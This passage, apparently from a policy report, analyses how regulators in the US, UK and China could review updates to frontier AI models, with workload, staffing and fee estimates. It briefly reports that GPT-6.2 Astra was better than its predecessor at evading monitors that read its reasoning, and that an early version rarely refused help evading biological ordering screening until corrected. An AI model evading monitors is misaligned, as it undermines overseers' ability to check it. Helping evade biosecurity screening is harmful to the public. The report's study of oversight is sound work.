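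OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, unlike GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it reached paying ChatGPT users and API customers on the same day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was its first public one to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In some tests, the model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither change would count under the June order's cyber benchmarks.

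SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra for private review on 26 October, 22 days before launch, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening meant to stop people ordering dangerous biological material. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

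The reviewers received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered their final report a week later, four days before the release. Early access was useful because OpenAI could still change the model and SecureBio could test the corrected version.

### Gaps in the public record

There appears to be no public record of a federal review of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. The order allows nondisclosure agreements, so the government may have tested any of these models in secret. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials decided that an update needed no review or didn't hear about it until launch.

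Press reports of delays are also inconclusive. Hale (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late. But OpenAI's changelog dates the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol to the same day, so the report may have been about a different version.

There is better evidence that a point release skipped a British government review. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's most recent launch at the time was Fable 5.1. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

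The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on its evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. The institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's commentary. Under a voluntary system, a government can therefore test one version, miss the next and test a later one. It then can't easily tell which update caused a change in behaviour.

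In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous month under the same name as the old model. The institutes had received the upgraded model before release and compared it with the earlier version and with models from OpenAI. No law required Anthropic to take part, but the exercise showed that officials can review an update before release even when the developer doesn't present it as a new model.

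### China's assessment and filing rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to models that a company develops and uses only internally. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must complete a security assessment and a filing. This covers services that can influence what many people think or do, and regulators have applied it broadly to chatbots.

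Filing a large language model in China works much like seeking approval. The company sends its own security assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, among other documents, to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can also test the model themselves, and the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to companies' models. The company launches the service to the public after completing the filing.

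The February 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* sets pass marks for the company's assessment. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. A national standard with the same title took effect in November 2025.

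Most of the risks in the 2024 standard concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. The standard also advises companies to watch for models that could write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass marks for those abilities. A US-style cyber review and a Chinese filing could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

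An app that only uses another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration procedure. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing, and local offices had registered 105 apps or features.

### What Chinese companies must do after a change

The 2023 measures require companies to amend or cancel filings under rules that the CAC and other agencies wrote earlier for recommendation algorithms. Separate rules from 2018 determine when an online service needs another security assessment. The table combines these rules with the 2024 standard.

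| Event | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the algorithm filing changes | Amend the filing | Within 10 working days after the change |
| A service adds functions that can influence public opinion | Submit a new security assessment | Before the functions launch |
| New technology greatly changes a service's influence on public opinion | Submit a new security assessment | Before the technology launches |
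| Growth in users greatly increases that influence | Submit a new security assessment | Within 30 working days |
| The company makes an "important" model update | Repeat its own security assessment | After the update |

These rules don't require a new filing for every retrained model. They also don't set a threshold, in computing power or measured ability, for an "important" update, so the company first judges whether an update qualifies. The 2024 standard requires the company to organise the repeat assessment itself, but doesn't expressly require it to wait for the CAC's approval.

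It is also unclear when a company must amend its algorithm filing, which includes the company's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If a company retrains its chatbot without changing the product's name or purpose, most of these details stay the same. The self-assessment report no longer describes the current model, but the rules are unclear on whether that counts as a change to the filed information. Local officials may expect more than the published rules require.

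The CAC's public lists record each model's name, company and filing date, but not its version history. Outsiders therefore can't use them to find out how often companies amended filings after retraining, or how often officials asked for a fresh assessment. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, but both could stay the same after the developer retrained the model.

Under these rules, a company could probably release Update A, the safety repair, immediately and repeat its assessment afterwards if it considered the repair important. It might also be able to release Update B immediately, because higher hacking scores would not change the service's influence on public opinion and so would not clearly trigger the 2018 rules. The company might still consider Update B important enough to test again.

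The browser in Update C would need an assessment before launch if it gave the service a new way to influence the public, such as posting on social media. A browser that only compared prices probably would not need one, even if it created other risks.

Update D, the series of thirty small fine-tunes, could take the model below the 95% refusal standard without requiring a new assessment. Suppose the model originally answered 2% of the questions it should refuse, and each fine-tune added half a percentage point. The seventh would raise the share to 5.5%, and a new assessment would show that the model no longer met the standard. But the company has to repeat the assessment only after an important update, and it could honestly consider each of the thirty too small to count as one.

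## Staff, time and money each approach assumes

A regulator that had to approve every update from five frontier developers could easily have 160 reviews open at once. If it approved only new models and point releases, it might have six. Few licensing proposals estimate how many updates the regulator would receive, and some provide no money for reviewing them.

### Reviews open at once

The average number of open reviews equals the number of submissions per year multiplied by the average length of a review in years. This rule from queueing theory, called Little's law, holds as long as the regulator finishes reviews as fast as submissions arrive.

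In a hypothetical example, five developers each year make one new model, four point releases, 24 fine-tunes and 100 smaller changes apiece, such as new system prompts, classifiers or tools. That is 645 changes in total. If each of the 25 new models and point releases went through a 90-day review, the longest that S. 5616 allows, about six reviews would be open at a time on average.

| What needs approval | Submissions a year | Open at once, 30-day reviews | 90-day reviews | 180-day reviews |
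|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models only | 5 | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New models and point releases | 25 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Fine-tunes as well | 145 | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| Every change | 645 | 53 | 159 | 318 |

The hypothetical developers release models slowly by 2026 standards. Anthropic launched models about every 23 days, or 16 times a year. If five companies launched at that pace, about 20 90-day reviews would be open at any time, rather than six. But developers facing a 90-day wait would probably bundle their changes. If each combined its 24 fine-tunes into six updates, the figure of 36 open reviews would fall to about 14, although some safety repairs would then wait for the next update.

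Ninety days may also be too long or too short. SecureBio finished its review of GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days, but that review covered only biological risks. A regulator covering several kinds of risk could run the tests at the same time if it had enough specialists, but otherwise it would have to run them one after another.

Some models would also be reviewed more than once. If the regulator prohibited five of the 25 larger releases and every developer asked for another review, it would have 30 reviews a year, with about seven open at any time. S. 5616 would give repeat reviews priority, so other developers would wait longer for first reviews.

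The number of open reviews would vary through the year. If the 25 submissions arrived at random, the regulator would have ten or more reviews open about 10% of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone made six launches, and a regulator with just enough staff for an average month would have fallen behind.

A permanent shortage is worse, because the backlog keeps growing. Suppose the regulator could finish 120 reviews a year but received 145. After a year it would be 25 reviews behind, and a new submission would wait about 76 extra days. After two years the extra wait would be about five months.

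### How many people the reviews would need

Suppose four people work full-time on each open review and each person costs the regulator $300,000 a year, including pay, benefits and office costs. With 90-day reviews, approving new models and point releases would take about 25 people and $7 million a year. Adding fine-tunes would raise this to 143 people and $43 million, and reviewing every change would take 636 people and $191 million. These figures leave out computing, managers and holidays.

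A sensible regulator, however, would spend less time on a new system prompt than on a new model. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, or roughly nine working days for one person, trying to defeat Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. This estimate assumes that a fine-tune takes about twice as long to review, 20 working days, because officials also have to check other risks. It also assumes 500 days for a new model, 250 for a point release and two for a smaller change. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the new models and point releases need 34 people. The fine-tunes bring the total to 45, and everything else brings it to 50.

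On these assumptions, reviewing all 645 changes takes less than 1.5 times as many people as reviewing only the 25 largest. But if each fine-tune took 100 days to review instead of 20, the regulator would need another 44 people. A law that required the same procedure for every submission would therefore be much more expensive than one that let officials decide on small changes quickly.

### Work under the other approaches

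Other approaches replace some full reviews with screening, planning or audits. The next table covers the same five developers and allows 90 days for each full review, plan approval or audit.

| Approach | Reviews, plans and audits a year | Open at once | Other work for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every change | 645 | 159 | None |
| Notice | 47 | 12 | Screening 645 notices |
| Pre-agreed change classes | 57 | 14 | Supplying tests and checking results |
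| Delegated approval | 42 | 10 | Supervising five company units |
| Developer licence | 10 | 2 or 3 | Following up incidents |

Under the notification duty, officials examine all 25 new models and point releases, one fine-tune in ten and one smaller change in fifty. Fewer than two people could screen all the notices at half a day each. But if officials chose which fine-tunes to examine at random, they would have a 90% chance of missing any particular dangerous one. They would need test results in each notice to choose better.

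With pre-agreed change classes, each developer has one plan that expires every six months, so the regulator approves ten plans a year. It also reviews the 25 larger releases, 12 fine-tunes and ten smaller changes that fall outside the plans. If each developer needed separate plans for three models, plans would rise to 30 a year and open cases to about 19.

In the illustrative change plan described earlier, the regulator supplies 5,000 new requests and 2,000 new hacking tasks for each update. For the 108 fine-tunes within the plans, the regulator would need 540,000 requests and 216,000 tasks a year. People could not write that many, so the regulator would have to generate most of them with AI and check a sample, or draw repeatedly from a large secret collection.

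Under delegation, the companies' units decide on 15 of the point releases and all the fine-tunes and smaller changes. The regulator reviews the other ten models and repeats the work on 32 of the 635 delegated decisions, about one in twenty. The companies do most of the work, since each unit makes 127 decisions a year. The regulator still needs people who can judge the units' work, which may require as much expertise as doing it.

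The developer licence looks cheapest because the regulator audits each company only twice a year. But each audit would cover about 65 changes, and examining them in any depth could take far longer than reviewing one model, so the last row probably understates the cost of this approach.

### What the bills provide

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill that would have let an office prohibit models, authorised $50 million but set no period for spending it. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. On the assumptions above, $50 million would pay 25 people to review new models and point releases for nearly seven years, or 143 people to review fine-tunes as well for about 14 months. The same money would also have had to cover writing security rules for sellers of AI chips, collecting reports on data centres and studying new risks.

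The bill let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. The office could also hire under the ordinary rules, so its total staff could exceed 50. Each of eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA, had to lend it at least one employee for at least a year. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

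The sponsors expected developers to do much of the work. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a summary from Senator Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test". Officials would review developers' results, which takes fewer people than running the tests. But to catch a developer that had tested badly or reported selectively, officials would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

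S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill for an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, authorises no money and has no clause on staffing or fees. The department would have to start the programme within 90 days of enactment, but its recommendations on future oversight, including any extra funding, would not be due until 360 days after enactment. Until Congress gave it more money, the department would have to take staff and computers from its other work.

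The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that would license outside verifiers, contains no appropriation either. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Verifiers and auditors would do most of the examining. Even so, if all five invented developers were very large, the new Under Secretary would receive at least 50 routine documents a year:

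- 20 quarterly summaries of the risks from models that the companies use internally
- 10 reports from verifiers and 10 responses from developers
- 5 compliance audits
- 5 renewed registrations

The bill requires officials to review every quarterly summary and every report a developer files about a serious safety incident. They could agree to less frequent summaries. Emergency orders would take more effort. To keep a model off the market for a year, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue a provisional order and a final one, then renew the final order three times, with new findings each time.

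The verifiers might be short of staff too. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. The same deadline would apply to all five developers, even if that verifier could take on only one of them. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers, but the bill does not expressly allow the deadline to be extended if there were too few.

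*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the earlier House draft from which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors drew their bill, would provide more money. It includes a part on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and would allocate $300 million for three years of frontier model evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. At $100 million a year, CAISI could pay the 143 people in the fine-tune example and have $57 million left for computing and other costs. Gizmodo noted that President Trump's June 2026 executive order could not supply that money without Congress.

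It is unclear how much money Senator Warner's two bills would provide. His July bill, S. 5061 (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and give the NSA 21 days to review each model. The NSA would then have one or two reviews open at once if it covered only the 25 larger releases, and about eight if it also covered fine-tunes. His September bill allows 45 days, which would roughly double those numbers. But the tests would take the same amount of work under either deadline, so the NSA would need more people on each model to finish in 21 days.

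### Comparison with existing regulators

No agency approves frontier models, so comparisons give only a rough idea of scale. The figures below come from different years and cover different jobs.

| Body | Staff or money | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical product safety | $4.6 billion, of which $2.4 billion came from company fees | 2024 |
| FAA, Aircraft Certification Service | More than 1,400 staff | 2024 |
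| CAISI | $300 million over three years, if Congress adopted the House draft | 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | 2025 |

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador takes the FDA and FAA figures from the agencies' documents. He argues that an AI regulator would hardly need a budget like the FDA's, because the FDA oversees around 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities. The FDA's $4.6 billion is about $150,000 per product. If S. 5616's $50 million had been a yearly budget, it would have been $2 million for each new model or point release in the example, or about $78,000 for each of the 645 changes.

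The British institute chooses which models to study, and companies can decline to take part, so its budget is a poor guide to what it would cost to answer every developer by a deadline. The EU AI Office enforces binding rules but does not approve models before release. Its staff includes lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers.

Drug regulators allow themselves more time for reviews than most AI proposals would. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of finishing an initial 60-day check. Its target for manufacturing changes that need prior approval is four months. If each review took four months, the hypothetical developers' 145 models, point releases and fine-tunes a year would keep about 48 reviews open at any time.

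### Hiring people who can do the work

Money may be easier to find than staff. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with around 9% of all doctorate holders and 15% of American workers. In a 2020 survey by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, AI doctorate holders ranked government below universities and companies for career growth, colleagues and freedom to pursue their own research. Background checks and security clearances deter other candidates.

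Higher pay would solve only part of this. If S. 5616's office had paid each of its 50 special hires $500,000 a year, their salaries would have used half of the $50 million in the first year. They might still have preferred to build models at a company. The Pentagon has had similar trouble recruiting cybersecurity specialists. "We really get out-recruited", Patrick Shanahan, then the acting defence secretary, said in 2019.

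Salvador replies that a regulator has some advantages over the companies. It sees confidential results from every developer and can use what it learned from one model when it examines the next. An official who had compared 30 versions from five companies might recognise a warning sign that a company's own tester, who knew only one family of models, would miss. But the regulator keeps this advantage only if its reviewers stay. If a quarter of them left each year, about 24% of those hired together would still be there after five years.

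Some of the work also doesn't require AI specialists. Lawyers can check whether a filing is complete, and software engineers can maintain the test systems. A regulator that reserved its few AI specialists for the 25 larger releases and the surprising test results could manage with far fewer than 143 of them.

### Access to weights and secure computers

To repeat a developer's tests, officials need somewhere to run the model. The cheapest option is to run it on the developer's own servers through a special connection. The developer then bears the security risk, but may be able to see the regulator's questions and train later versions on them.

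If officials ran the model on government computers, the test questions would stay secret, but the government would have to protect the model files from theft by foreign intelligence services. Storing the files would be easier than running them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so all 145 retrained versions in the example would fit in about 290 terabytes. Running them fast enough to finish thousands of tests would take expensive chips, and comparing an update with an older version would take roughly twice as many.

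The regulator could reduce the risk by deleting most versions after testing and keeping only the latest one and the fixed baseline for each developer. With five developers and one main model each, it would hold ten sets of weights. It could instead test models in a sealed room in each developer's data centre, on machines that only officials control. The weights would never leave the building, and the developer would not see the test questions. Five such rooms would cost more to equip than one government centre, but a break-in would expose only one company's models.

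The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules on their yearly compliance auditors, including bans on copying material or taking notes and a requirement to work on the developer's premises. These rules protect trade secrets, but they would also slow the audits, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare this year's model with last year's.

### Automated tests and false alarms

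Automated tests offer the best chance of checking every change without hundreds of reviewers. A computer can send thousands of requests to a new version overnight, and officials need to look only at the versions with worrying results. Some tests still need people, such as trials of whether a model helps a novice plan an attack, but a regulator could keep those for new models and large updates.

False alarms could use up much of the saving. Suppose the regulator runs ten tests on each of the 620 fine-tunes and smaller changes, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless version. About 59 harmless updates a year would set off at least one alarm. If each led to a 90-day review, the regulator would have nearly 15 more reviews open at once, more than twice the number open for all new models and point releases.

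A cheap remedy is to repeat any failed test with fresh questions and send the update to a person only if it fails again. If the two results are independent, this cuts false alarms to fewer than one a year. It would also let through a few harmful updates that fail the first test and pass the second by luck. For the most severe risks, the regulator might prefer to accept more false alarms.

A regulator would probably use AI models to write test questions and grade the answers, since people could not read millions of responses. The best models for this work come from the companies the regulator oversees. Using one company's model to test another's would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, although the grading model might miss errors that it also makes. Officials would need to check a random sample of the grades by hand.

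### Fees and the risk of capture

Companies could pay for much of this, as drug makers do. User fees from the companies it regulates supplied slightly more than half of the FDA's 2024 budget for medical product safety, and Salvador suggests a similar arrangement for AI. If five developers split the $43 million for reviewing models, point releases and fine-tunes, each would pay $8.6 million a year. Over three years, that comes to $25.8 million, or about a quarter of 1% of the $10 billion that a company must spend on AI development to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. Split the same way, the $191 million for reviewing every change would come to little more than 1%.

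The FRONTIER Act already has most of the provisions needed to make developers fund the whole system. Its fees must cover the cost of administering "this subsection", which means registration. Changing that phrase to "this Act" would extend the fees to everything else the Act requires.

If developers paid a fee for each update they filed, they could save money by bundling changes or deciding that a borderline change didn't need to be filed. They would also have to pay extra to file a safety repair. The FDA charged for some supplements to drug applications until a 2017 law abolished the fee, and it now collects a yearly fee for each approved drug instead. It still charges for new applications, at about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for one that needs clinical data. An AI regulator could likewise charge for new models and fund its work on updates from a yearly fee.

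The main objection to fees is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials whose salaries depend on developers may hesitate to refuse them. Companies can also bargain over what their fees buy, as the drug industry does every few years when it negotiates targets for review times with the FDA before Congress renews the fees. *Certified Safe* warns about capture and notes that such fees generally go towards particular goals, such as making approval less burdensome. Companies have less reason to pay for investigations of products already on sale, and most AI updates are made to such products.

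Congress could reduce developers' influence over a fee-funded regulator by fixing the fee in law and making it payable whatever the regulator decides. A developer could then not punish a refusal by withholding money. Congress could also let the regulator spend the fees on monitoring and surprise tests as well as on faster reviews. Funding the regulator through taxes also has risks, because a hostile Congress could cut its budget after an unpopular decision, and companies would lobby for the cut.

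The small number of payers is a harder problem. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, but an AI regulator might have only five, and if two merged or one failed, a flat fee per company would bring in a fifth less. The regulator would depend less on any one developer if taxes funded its permanent staff and test systems and fees covered the changing volume of reviews.
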